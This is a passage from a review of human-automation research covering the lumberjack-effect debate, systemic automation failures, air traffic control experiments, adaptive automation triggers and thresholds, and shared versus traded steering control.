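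Wickens and colleagues also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had played down what the operators said. Crews' ratings showed a statistically reliable trend toward more of the problems associated with being out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning responded that the crews might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, and that experiments would be unnecessary if researchers could rely on opinions. Even so, experienced operators may notice that they are following a process less closely well before their performance drops, particularly if they work harder to compensate.

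The study also had only eight crews. That is few for detecting a difference in recovery, and a non-significant result from a small sample doesn't show that automation has no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that their statistical power may have been somewhat low, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They put the power of this larger analysis at .94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had in mind. The differences were again far from significant (p = .78 for response time and .70 for task performance). This larger analysis is their best answer, and Endsley did not address it when she raised sample size again in 2024.

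The remaining objection was that nobody had measured routine performance. Without that measurement, the experiment cannot show whether automation helped in normal operation and hurt performance after a failure. It can still test the second half of the prediction, that recovery gets worse as automation increases, and it found no sign of that.

Wickens and colleagues called it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies in control rooms, and they encouraged more studies like this one. Jamieson and Skraaning asked designers not to rely on the effect there until someone demonstrates it. The two groups disagree less than their tone suggests, and mostly over which side should have to produce the evidence.

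### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the stuck valve led to a broader one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Most experiments use what they called an elementary failure, a sudden and unexplained loss of function, such as a program that misses a conflict between two aircraft for no reason the participant could discover.

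In a systemic failure, the automation works as designed, but conditions around it cause it to act inappropriately. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter reading caused the automatic throttle to cut engine power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot that masked a failing engine over the Pacific is a similar case. Skraaning and Jamieson also described breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as when a system enters a mode that the operator can't see.

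The distinction matters for situation awareness because the operator needs to know different things in each case. If a program stops, she needs to know the state of the process so that she can take over. If a sensor is wrong, the automation keeps acting on the false reading, and she first has to realise that the reading is false. Knowing what the display shows could even mislead her.

The journal published fifteen commentaries. Many commentators agreed that experiments should use more realistic failures, and none defended the usual ones as representative. One pair searched the research on automated driving and found only two studies with systemic failures. Endsley, however, thought the classification mixed causes with effects, and she pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that this evidence was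 missing. Skraaning (2024) described a small simulator laboratory for collecting it, where operators work alone on a simulated small modular reactor while researchers study how systemic failures affect them.

Endsley also defended the lumberjack effect. She argued that more automation raises the probability that an operator will lose track of the situation, so a few experiments without the effect do not refute it. As support, she cited Gawron's list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and attributed 58% of them at least partly to reduced awareness or being out of the loop.

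A few null results cannot refute a probabilistic claim, but such a claim helps designers only if they know roughly how much the probability rises and under what conditions. They can't learn this from the accident list, because it leaves out the flights that went well.

Endsley wrote that more automation frees attention, which operators can use to take in more information. If they have other tasks, those tasks take up that attention instead and awareness falls. This would explain why awareness rose in the boxes game, where students had nothing else to do. She thought the nuclear crews were in a similar position because they were working through a checklist with no competing task.

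Skraaning and Jamieson said this was wrong about their experiment, in which problems accumulated and crews had to diagnose and handle several at once. Competing tasks may well matter, as Endsley argued, but they cannot explain all the results of the older experiments either. Three of those in the meta-analysis gave people a single task and measured awareness. Awareness rose in the boxes game but fell in Endsley and Kiris's navigation task and in the telerobot experiment. When Kaber and Endsley later added a gauge for people to monitor alongside the boxes, the tau for awareness was still slightly positive, at .26.

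Endsley also criticised the study's method. She thought crews would expect a stuck valve after the first scenario, which would make later ones easier, and she noted that the error bars for awareness overlapped between conditions. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that some crews never found the block-valve solution even though the same kind of fault kept returning. They also argued, correctly, that overlapping error bars mean little when the same crews work in every condition, because the bars include differences between crews that the comparison removes. The repeated faults are a more serious limitation, since Wickens expects the greatest harm on the first failure, and these crews had met several by their fourth scenario.

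### Seconds lost in air traffic control

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment than any of these. They trained 204 students at the University of Western Australia to run a simulated airspace, accepting aircraft as they arrived, handing them off as they left and keeping them apart.

Half the students used a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which ones would come too close and order one aircraft in each of those pairs to climb. The other half used a higher degree, which found the conflicts and ordered the climb itself. The two systems therefore fell on opposite sides of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues had proposed.

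Each student worked for three half-hour sessions containing 30 conflicts. The automation handled 24 of them correctly, a reliability of 80%. For the other six, it gave no highlight or took no action, so the student had to notice and resolve the conflict unaided.

Students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation. In that time, an aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles, and the simulation required aircraft at the same altitude to stay five nautical miles apart. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved (p = .14).

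Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, because the experiment was already long and more questions would have interrupted it further. The delay could come from poor awareness, but the students with highlighting also had much more practice, because they resolved every conflict by hand while the others did so only when the automation failed. Students with more automation also trusted it considerably more, which may have led them to check it less. They reported slightly lower workload and engagement, though neither difference was clearly significant.

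Students who used the highlighting were more likely to intervene between aircraft that would have passed safely. Such false alarms are less dangerous than missed conflicts, but in busy airspace they would create needless work for controllers and crews.

The experiment mainly tested whether an operator's condition predicts a slow or failed recovery. Every three minutes the simulation paused, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload rose one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.40, and a rise in trust improved them by a factor of 1.36. These relationships did not depend on which automation the student had.

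Some of this contradicts a 2022 experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, which had the same higher degree of automation and the same number of students using it. In that experiment, students recovered more slowly when their trust rose, especially if their trust was already high. Rising fatigue made the least tired students faster, and workload made no difference. In the 2025 experiment, students with the higher degree of automation showed neither the trust effect nor the fatigue effect, and rising workload reduced their accuracy. Because such similar experiments gave conflicting results on whether trust helps or hurts, an operator's ratings do not yet reliably predict that she will be slow to take over.

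### When less automation fails worse

Students can learn from six failures in an hour and a half that the automation is unreliable. In another 2025 experiment at the University of Western Australia, 192 people did a similar task in which the automation failed only once. This is closer to real work, and Wickens expects the most harm under these conditions.

The result was nearly the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. When the automation failed, people who relied on highlighting missed the conflict more often, by 42 percentage points, than people whose automation resolved conflicts by itself. The highlighting users seem to have let it decide where they looked, so they gave little attention to a pair of aircraft that wasn't highlighted.

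The researchers also gave some participants both kinds of automation. When the automatic resolution failed but the highlighting still worked, these participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only automatic resolution, and they missed it slightly less often. When both failed together, they missed the conflict more often than those who had only automatic resolution, by 15 percentage points.

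This is a serious problem for the idea that automation is safe if it only supports the operator with information. Highlighting leaves the decision to the operator, but it affects which decisions she realises she has to make. The students in the other experiment may have coped better because repeated failures had taught them to look beyond the highlighted pairs.

An experiment at Wright State University tested the trade-off more directly. Participants worked with low, medium and high degrees of automation, which worked for some participants and failed for others. If the lumberjack effect is real, a higher degree of automation should help the first group and hurt the second. Both the degree of automation and its reliability affected performance, but the experiment found no interaction between them, and so no evidence that failures did more harm at higher degrees.

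Few of these newer studies measure awareness directly, and operators' own impressions are a poor substitute. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a simulator study at Macquarie University in which drivers using automation overestimated their situation awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand.

Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that researchers have established the lumberjack effect only with trained operators in bounded domains. Nearly a billion people now use generative AI, and Pak leaves open whether the effect persists, grows or changes for them. The trained operators were often students with about an hour of practice, so the gap in expertise may be smaller than "trained" suggests. But those students knew what counted as a failure,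 because the simulation defined a conflict as two aircraft coming too close. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise an unfamiliar contract may have no comparable way to tell that the summary is wrong.

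## What happens when the level shifts during work?

Most of the experiments described so far kept each person at one degree of automation until something failed. But workload usually changes during a shift. Our air traffic controller may have two aircraft on her screen at four in the morning and twenty at eight. A fixed level of automation may leave her idle at four or overloaded at eight.

Adaptive automation is meant to solve this by changing the level during the work. Taylor (2013) points out in *What to Automate* that an autopilot is only adaptable, since the pilot has to adjust it, whereas an adaptive system adjusts itself.

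An overloaded operator needs a higher level of automation, while one who is drifting out of the loop needs a lower level. The case for giving work back to the operator rests partly on a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, described in Montgomery's *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (2001). People in a flight simulation detected more engine faults when the computer briefly handed engine monitoring back to them than when it monitored the engines throughout.

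### Levels on a schedule

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) combined intermediate levels of automation with changes over time in how work was divided between operator and machine, to try to keep the operator's workload manageable. Researchers had studied the two approaches separately, but nobody had worked out which levels an adaptive system should use or how to schedule the changes.

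The thirty players in Kaber's doctoral research had a gauge to monitor alongside the boxes. They worked with five of Endsley and Kaber's ten levels: batch processing, shared control, blended decision making, supervisory control and full automation. In the adaptive conditions, automation alternated with manual play and took up 20, 40 or 60% of the time. Kaber and Endsley compared these conditions with purely manual and fully automated control.

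The level of automation had the most influence on how well people played and on their situation awareness. Low-level automation (batch processing) gave the best performance, and intermediate levels gave better awareness. *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) found that awareness was better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring and implementation. However, the better awareness did not come with better performance or lower workload.

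The share of time under automation had the most influence on how demanding people found the game and how well they monitored the gauge. When the computer helped for longer, people had more attention to spare and monitored the gauge better. According to the abstract of Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, the schedule had little effect on awareness or game performance compared with the level.

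In this study, choosing the best level and the best schedule separately would not have produced the best combination. The longest period of automation gave the best performance overall, but batch processing, the best level overall, was not the best level on that schedule.

Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels and adaptive automation were both useful and had different benefits. Their experiment moved participants between distinct levels but did not compare sudden moves with gradual ones, so it is not evidence that sudden moves are better. It also changed the level on a schedule, regardless of the participant's state. Designers can therefore learn something from it about how much of the time to automate, but not about whether well-timed help works better.

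### What can trigger a shift

The system needs some sign of when to help. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list five options: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, models that predict when operators will struggle, and combinations of these. The table applies the first four to our controller and adds self-report.

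| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Two aircraft are five minutes from a conflict | Designers can tie it to established procedures | Designers have to foresee the event, and it shows nothing about how she is coping |
| Performance | She misses two calls from pilots | It reflects how this controller is doing now | It shows a problem only after the problem has begun |
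| Physiology | Her brain activity suggests drowsiness | Sensors can measure it continuously without interrupting her | The signals are noisy and hard to interpret |
| Model | Past data show that controllers make more errors at the morning peak | She knows when to expect the shift | She may differ from the average controller, and today may differ from past days |
| Self-report | She rates her workload 9 out of 10 | It is cheap and needs no sensors | It interrupts her, and she may misjudge her own state |

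Performance triggers are especially hard to use in highly automated work. A controller who only watches a computer may go ten minutes without doing anything that can be scored, so the system has no performance to measure when she is most likely to lose track. Operators' own ratings are not an obvious substitute, since they gave conflicting predictions of slow takeovers in the two experiments by Griffiths and colleagues.

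### Why one threshold is not enough

Most triggers produce a number, and the designer must choose which values cause a shift. Suppose the computer scores our controller's workload from 0 to 100 once a minute, based on how quickly she answers pilots. When the score rises above 60, the computer starts resolving conflicts itself. If 60 is the only threshold, it returns the job to her as soon as the score is 60 or lower. If the designer adds a second threshold at 45, the computer keeps the job until the score falls below 45.

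The table shows who resolves conflicts under each rule. The scores are invented.

| Minute | Workload score | One threshold (60) | Two thresholds (60 and 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | Controller | Controller |
| 2 | 58 | Controller | Controller |
| 3 | 63 | Computer | Computer |
| 4 | 59 | Controller | Computer |
| 5 | 62 | Computer | Computer |
| 6 | 57 | Controller | Computer |
| 7 | 64 | Computer | Computer |
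| 8 | 58 | Controller | Computer |
| 9 | 61 | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | 54 | Controller | Computer |
| 11 | 47 | Controller | Computer |
| 12 | 38 | Controller | Controller |

From minute 3 to minute 9, her workload hardly changes, but her score moves between 57 and 64 and keeps crossing 60. With one threshold, the job switches between her and the automation eight times in twelve minutes, compared with twice when there are two thresholds. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

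Because of the gap, the computer resolves conflicts for nine minutes under the second rule but only four under the first, so the controller gets less practice and may follow the traffic less closely. She could probably have taken the job back at minute 10.

The table also leaves out the effect of the computer's help on her score, although the help is meant to lower her workload. Suppose that in steady traffic she scores 65 without help and 55 with it. With one threshold, the computer takes the job at 65, her score falls to 55, the computer gives the job back, and her score returns to 65. This cycle repeats for as long as the traffic stays the same. With a second, lower threshold of 45 for giving the job back, the computer keeps the job at 55 and the switching stops.

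If the help lowered her score by 25 points instead, it would fall to 40 and the switching would start again. The gap therefore has to be at least as large as the relief from the automation, plus an allowance for random variation in the scores. If the relief is *r* points and the scores vary by up to *n* points in either direction, a gap of *r* + 2*n* is enough to prevent switching in steady traffic. With a relief of 10 points and a variation of 2, a gap of 14 points is enough, so the 15 points between 45 and 60 are sufficient.

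Another remedy is to wait for a second consecutive high score before shifting. In the example, the controller never scores above 60 twice in a row, so this rule would prevent all the switching but also leave her without help, even though she spends seven minutes close to her limit. A designer can also allow shifts only at fixed intervals, which caps the number of shifts but may delay one that she needs.

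### Who should order the shift?

Rouse argued in 1988 that the machine would probably have to start the shift, because the person who needs help is already too busy. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, quotes this argument and adds that in adaptive automation the pilot and the system share control over changes. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, recognised that the authority to order a shift can also come in degrees. A computer could order the shift, recommend it or leave the decision entirely to the operator.

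In work for NASA, Montgomery compared several of these arrangements. Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs between set limits, reset gauges that rose too high and clicked on bars that turned red. The computer could take over the gauges. In one condition, only the student could switch this on and off. In the others, the computer switched it on when the student's performance fell below a set standard, and either the student or the computer switched it off.

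Students who switched the automation on and off themselves had it on for an average of 19 screen updates, compared with 53 when the computer switched it on and the student switched it off, and 30 when the computer did both. They didn't use it more when the reservoirs became harder to control. This fits Rouse's argument that overloaded people may not ask for help.

However, the scoring gave students a reason not to ask, because they earned 20 points for each gauge they correctly reset by hand and nothing for those the computer reset. Students who controlled the switching scored an average of 1,714 points, while those using the lowest-scoring computer-ordered method averaged 1,367. When Montgomery estimated the scores with credit for the computer's resets, both averages came to about 1,870. Students controlled the reservoirs about as well whether they or the computer ordered the shifts.

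The clearest disadvantage of computer-ordered shifts was confusion about the current mode. A student who pressed a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges had apparently forgotten that the task was automated. The table shows how often this happened.

| Who switched the automation on | Who switched it off | Mistaken key presses per 100 automated updates |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 1.4 |
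| Computer | Student | 6.1 |
| Computer | Computer | 9.4 |

The computer announced its shifts with a tone and a change in the mode display. Students still made more mistakes when the computer turned automation both on and off than when they turned it off themselves, even though they spent less time in automation.

In a second experiment with 18 students, Montgomery tried a compromise in which the computer sounded a tone to recommend a shift and the student pressed a key to make it. If the student ignored the advice, the mode display changed from white to blue, then green, yellow and red. Mistaken key presses were not significantly more common with this method than when the computer switched the automation on and the student switched it off.

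Pressing the key may well have helped students remember the mode. But the second experiment had no condition in which the computer switched in both directions, so the apparent improvement comes from comparing two experiments with different students. A better test would have the same people use both methods.

The second experiment also tested waiting until performance had stayed poor for two updates before shifting the level. This reduced the time spent in automation by about a fifth and raised the average score from 1,377 to 1,577, though students caught slightly fewer gauge signals. The scoring again favoured manual work, and the difference in scores was no longer significant after the same adjustment. The rule may still be worth using, because it reduced reliance on automation without worsening students' control of the reservoirs.

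### Help with several vehicles

Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether help works better when it depends on the operator's performance. Sixteen young adults supervised a drone and a ground robot on simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets from the drone's pictures, dealt with obstacles in the robot's path, answered radio calls, and pressed a key when they noticed that an icon had moved on the map.

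A target-recognition program could take over identifying targets. In the manual condition, participants never had it. In the static condition, it started halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it started halfway through only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four changes on the map. Once started, it stayed on until the end of the mission.

The table gives the averages for each condition. Workload covers the whole mission, and the other results come from the second half.

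| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive | Was adaptive clearly better than static? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% | Yes |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% | No |
| Time to answer own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s | Yes |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 | Yes |

Both kinds of automation improved awareness compared with manual work, but adaptive automation was not clearly better than static automation on the awareness questions. Each half of a mission included only two of these questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Parasuraman and colleagues also treat noticing changes on the map as a sign of awareness, and adaptive automation did have an advantage on that measure. They report the advantage as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The increase was from 42.9 to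 57.8, which is about 35%.

Better timing can't easily explain this advantage. Each participant flew four missions in the adaptive condition, 64 in total, and the program started in 60 of them. In those 60, participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Every participant got the help when the workload was high. Leaving out the participants who had gone without the program did not change the results.

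Identical help should not work better just because a computer first checked whether the person needed it. With only sixteen participants, the difference may be due to chance or to an unintended feature of the adaptive missions. The experiment gives good evidence that a target-recognition program helps a busy operator, but much weaker evidence that making the program adaptive adds any benefit.

Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adaptive automation evens out differences between people. In one set of low-workload missions, the three participants who did well enough to go without the program noticed many more changes than the other thirteen in the first half, but not in the second. The program may have brought the others up to their level, but the researchers chose these three for high scores on only four changes, so some had probably been lucky and would have scored lower next time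 anyway.

### Giving work back to inattentive controllers

Adaptive automation can also reduce the computer's role when an operator's attention fades. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested this with 14 professional controllers from Italy. They estimated each controller's vigilance using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

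The controllers supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute scenarios. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level and did nearly everything. In the other, the computer checked the EEG score every five minutes and switched the automation to a low level if the controller had mostly been inattentive. At the low level, controllers had to accept incoming aircraft and resolve conflicts themselves. The screen highlighted aircraft they had not looked at recently, and questions about the traffic appeared. When the controller's vigilance recovered, the automation returned to its highest level.

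With adaptive automation, the average vigilance score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of time controllers spent in low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. Vigilance declined by 21% between the first and last five minutes, instead of 50%. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner. Their reports of workload and mind wandering did not differ significantly between the two scenarios.

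These results are encouraging but hard to interpret because of how Di Flumeri and colleagues calibrated the EEG score. Each controller first did a 15-minute session at the highest level of automation. The researchers assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five, and trained the program to tell the two apart. During the first five minutes, they asked the controller two questions about the traffic, so the program may have partly learned to recognise the brain activity of someone answering or expecting a question. Controllers were also asked questions at the low level of automation, so that level could have raised the score without making them any more likely to notice a problem.

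The abstract mentions performance measures that support the results, but according to the article, the researchers could not measure performance because the automation left controllers too little to do. The experiment therefore shows that giving people more work changes their brain activity and where they look, but not that it helps them catch a failure.

It also doesn't show that the EEG trigger was necessary. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random shifts in level, which they expect would also help, though less. If random shifts helped just as much, shifting the level on a timer would work as well as using the fifteen-electrode EEG.

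### What a shift costs the operator

A system that adds help when the operator is busy has to take it away later. Perry and colleagues studied this in simulated air traffic control with eight people. Participants also monitored a gauge, and the computer used their performance on it to measure workload. The computer began helping with the traffic when they did badly on the gauge and stopped when they did well again. It helped with one of the four stages of automation in each trial, and the stage varied between trials.

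During the manual periods, participants landed fewer aircraft safely when the computer had been recommending decisions or carrying out actions than when it had been gathering or analysing information. Perry and colleagues suggest that people needed time to go back to finding conflicts themselves after relying on a decision aid. The computer withdrew its help because the operator seemed to be coping, not because anything had failed, but the withdrawal still made some of the manual work worse.

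This result resembles the boundary between information and action that Onnasch and colleagues proposed for automation failures. Eight people are too few to confirm it, but the result gives designers a reason to be more careful about withdrawing a decision aid than about removing an extra label from the screen.

The awareness results were mixed. Perception was best when the computer helped gather information. Comprehension was slightly better in manual periods than in automated ones, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). Contrary to the 2004 results from the boxes game, Perry and colleagues had expected help with decisions to reduce awareness. But overall awareness was no worse with the decision aid than with the other kinds of help.

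Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reviews experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which shifts in automation level triggered by poor performance sometimes made people feel more burdened, tired and anxious than shifts triggered by events or by the people themselves. People may worry about losing control whenever they make a mistake. An operator about to correct their own small error may also find the computer's intervention more disruptive than finishing the correction.

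Adaptable automation avoids much of this surprise, but it gives the operator another task. Our controller has to notice that she is getting overloaded, decide which job to hand over and operate the switch while traffic is building up. She also has to remember to take the job back. When there is time, a sensible compromise seems to be for the system to recommend the change and let her accept it with one key press.

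### Is shifting better than staying put?

Johnson's meta-analysis covered 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. Changing the level during work improved task performance by 0.35 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) and a group of safety measures by 0.30, and reduced workload by 0.50. All three confidence intervals excluded zero. By the usual convention, these effects are small to moderate.

These averages do not show whether a changing level is better than a fixed one, because the comparison group included both static automation and purely manual work. An average that mixes the two could show a benefit even if adaptation itself contributed nothing. In the experiment with the drone and the ground robot, awareness with a changing level was more than double that with manual work, but not clearly better than with static automation. The safety measures also combine situation awareness with responses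 to critical events and failures, so their average does not estimate the effect on awareness.

The review also included systems in which the operator changes the level, so its averages don't apply only to shifts initiated by the machine. Johnson found the largest benefits with triggers based on the operator's state, and the smallest and least consistent benefits with triggers based on performance. This supports further work on physiological triggers, but the studies also differed in their tasks and in how people were told about the shifts, so the trigger may not explain the difference in benefits.

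None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over a long period. This is a serious gap, because keeping operators in practice is one of the main arguments for giving work back to them. Two studies tested manual performance after people had used adaptive automation. One found no difference from static automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

The size of the shift may matter too. The Italian controllers moved only between a very high level and a low one, and Di Flumeri and colleagues recommend testing intermediate levels. In the 2004 boxes experiment, switching from manual play to batch processing was a smaller change than switching to supervisory control, but the player's work after the switch also differed. To isolate the size of the shift, an experimenter would have to bring people to the same level from different starting levels and compare their performance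 in the first minute or so after the shift.

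## Does sharing control continuously keep people more aware than switching?

Montgomery's students sometimes seemed to forget that the computer had taken over a task. If the person and the machine share a task continuously, there is no switch to keep track of, so some engineers expect this approach to keep operators in the loop. They have tested the idea mostly on car steering, which suits a blend because the driver's input and the computer's are both angles that a system can average.

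### Blending two commands

The basic blend is a weighted average, in which *a* is the authority weight:

command = (1 − *a*) × the person's input + *a* × the machine's input

Suppose a driver in a bend turns the wheel 12 degrees to the left, a lane-keeping computer calculates that 4 degrees is enough, and *a*, the computer's share of control, is 0.25. The command is then 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4, or 10 degrees to the left.

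Averaging works here because both inputs point the same way. Suppose instead that a crate sits in the middle of the lane, with room to pass on either side, and any turn of at least 15 degrees will clear it. The driver turns 20 degrees left and the computer turns 20 degrees right. Either turn alone would avoid the crate, but with equal weights the two average to zero and the car drives straight into it.

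With left as positive, the command in this example is 20 × (1 − 2*a*). The car clears the crate only if *a* is at most 0.125 or at least 0.875. Any weight in between, three-quarters of the range, causes a collision that neither the driver nor the computer would have caused alone.

The driver can respond by turning further. Clearing the crate on the left would take a turn of 30 degrees with a weight of 0.3, but 155 degrees with a weight of 0.8, which is hard to do in the second or two the driver has.

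Abrupt switching is a special case of the same formula, in which *a* jumps between 0 and 1. The jolt at the handover equals the change in *a* times the difference between the two inputs. Suppose the computer is steering 10 degrees to the left through a bend and the driver's input is zero. If *a* drops from 1 to 0 instantly, the car loses all 10 degrees of steering at once. If *a* falls steadily over five seconds, the car loses 2 degrees per second, and the driver has a chance to notice the drift and correct it.

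If the driver is already steering 10 degrees to the left, the two methods give the same result. A gradual handover therefore helps most when the driver is unprepared. It only gives the driver more time, though, and the car is left with no one steering it if the driver still hasn't started after five seconds.

### Two pairs of hands on one wheel

When a computer averages the inputs electronically, the driver's hands may be at one angle while the car steers at another. Haptic shared control avoids this mismatch because a motor pushes on the steering wheel the driver is holding, and that wheel stays linked to the front wheels. The driver can feel which way the computer is steering, and can go along with it or push back without switching it off.

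*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compares continuous shared control to two people moving a piece of furniture. Drivers can tighten their grip and tense their muscles to override the motor, or relax to let it lead.

In a simple model of how this changes the authority weight, the driver's arms and the motor are two springs, each pulling the wheel towards its own angle. The wheel settles at a weighted average of the two angles, and the motor's weight, *a*, is its stiffness divided by the total stiffness. If the two are equally stiff, *a* is 0.5. If the driver tenses up to three times the motor's stiffness, *a* falls to 0.25. The model ignores the wheel's tendency to return to the centre, but it shows how a driver can shift authority smoothly without pressing a button. The crate is still a problem, since two equally stiff springs pulling in opposite directions hold the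 wheel straight, but the driver can feel the opposition and pull harder.

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, define shared control more strictly than many engineers do. The person and the machine must act on a task at the same time, and each must be able to do it alone under the right conditions. A lane-departure warning doesn't qualify because the driver still does all the steering. The computers that stabilise some military aircraft don't qualify either, because no pilot could fly those aircraft without them. One car can combine shared and traded control, for example by sharing the steering while adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, takes over the speed.

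In a 2012 article advocating haptic shared control, Abbink, Mulder and Boer argued that people who remain responsible for a machine should share control with it instead of trading control back and forth. According to de Winter and colleagues, Abbink sees the main purpose as keeping people in the loop so that they can catch the automation's errors when it suddenly reaches its limits, with better steering as a side benefit.

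Frank Flemisch and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2003, modelled on a horse and rider. The rider directs the horse closely on a tight rein and lets it find more of its own way on a loose one. The two communicate through forces, and each learns how the other behaves. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) places this kind of cooperation on a scale of assistance and automation, on which levels are "not rigid boundaries but rather fluid interfaces".

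Flemisch and colleagues warn that users can tell only a limited number of modes apart and that too many cause dangerous confusion. In their view, levels mainly help engineers, while drivers experience modes and the transitions between them. The tight and loose reins are two named modes. A designer can therefore use a continuous scale to think about a car and still give the driver only two or three settings.

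### The debate between Abbink and de Winter

For about ten years, David Abbink and Joost de Winter debated sharing and trading control in front of their students at Delft University of Technology, and Bastiaan Petermeijer then added nuance. Their 2022 article is a written version of this debate. Abbink and de Winter deliberately took opposing positions, so neither side's case is a balanced review.

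Abbink argues that the well-known problems of automation come from switching control between human and computer. A driver who continuously feels the computer's steering stays active, keeps practising, and learns where the automation is weak. The driver also never has to take over after doing nothing. A warning needs a threshold, so it will be too sensitive for some drivers and too late for others, whereas a force on the wheel can grow gradually. The force also engages fast reflexes like those people use when walking or cycling.

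His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers using haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all the drivers using ordinary automation went off the road. De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that its danger has to be weighed against the crashes that automation prevents. The study also may not show greater awareness, because the drivers who shared control already had their hands on the wheel and may have recovered faster without understanding the situation any better.

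De Winter thinks the benefits of haptic guidance are small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were an average of 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with guidance and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106 km/h, which offsets some of the safety gain. Because automation can already keep a car in its lane more accurately than a person, he sees no reason to put a person in the loop for lane keeping.

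He also argues that sharing doesn't get rid of confusion about modes. A driver who follows the computer's path closely feels almost no force, so may not know whether the system is on. The driver and the computer can also conflict. If the driver wants to overtake while the computer is keeping the car in its lane, the wheel pushes back. A computer can try to predict what the driver wants, but it will sometimes be wrong, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off. As for the horse, he points out that riding is difficult and dangerous.

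De Winter's strongest numbers concern emergencies. He uses a simulator experiment on swerving to avoid a pedestrian to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 such cases. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He expects 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. He says that automation alone would still lead to the fewest collisions if it steered correctly in only 75% of cases.

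This is good evidence that a person can spoil a correct manoeuvre when there is no time to think. Abbink considers it irrelevant, because emergency systems step in only at the last moment and do things that people can't. De Winter accuses him of excluding a counterexample to protect his argument. The dispute tells us little about awareness, because a driver with under a second to respond can't do much with a better understanding of the situation.

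### Responsibility, and tasks with no halfway point

Designers of traded control can at least make it clear who is in charge. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, say that the operator "should know who does what work and when". A switch with a clear display can meet this requirement. In blended control, both do the work, in proportions that may change from one moment to the next. After a crash, investigators could use a recording of the forces to find out who pushed which way, but they could not tell from it who should have given way.

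Abbink draws the opposite conclusion about responsibility, arguing that drivers should share control if they are responsible for what the automation does, and that traded control is better once the manufacturer takes responsibility. Manufacturers mostly leave legal responsibility with drivers, and in one survey people blamed the driver for a crash after a sudden automation failure. He thinks it is unfair to blame people for a process they have been kept out of. This is a persuasive argument about fairness, but it doesn't show that a vibrating or turning wheel makes drivers more aware.

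In some tasks, the human's and computer's inputs can't be blended. Suppose our air traffic controller wants to send the northbound airliner up to 36,000 feet and the computer proposes 34,000 feet. Averaging the two would send it to 35,000 feet, where the other aircraft is. She also can't half-approve an order. She and the computer can share the decision only by proposing, choosing and approving, which an authority weight doesn't describe.

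The results from steering carry over only partly to control rooms. A person guiding a robotic arm on the seabed can share control with the automation continuously, but much of a control-room supervisor's work consists of separate decisions.

### Constant guidance or guidance near the edge

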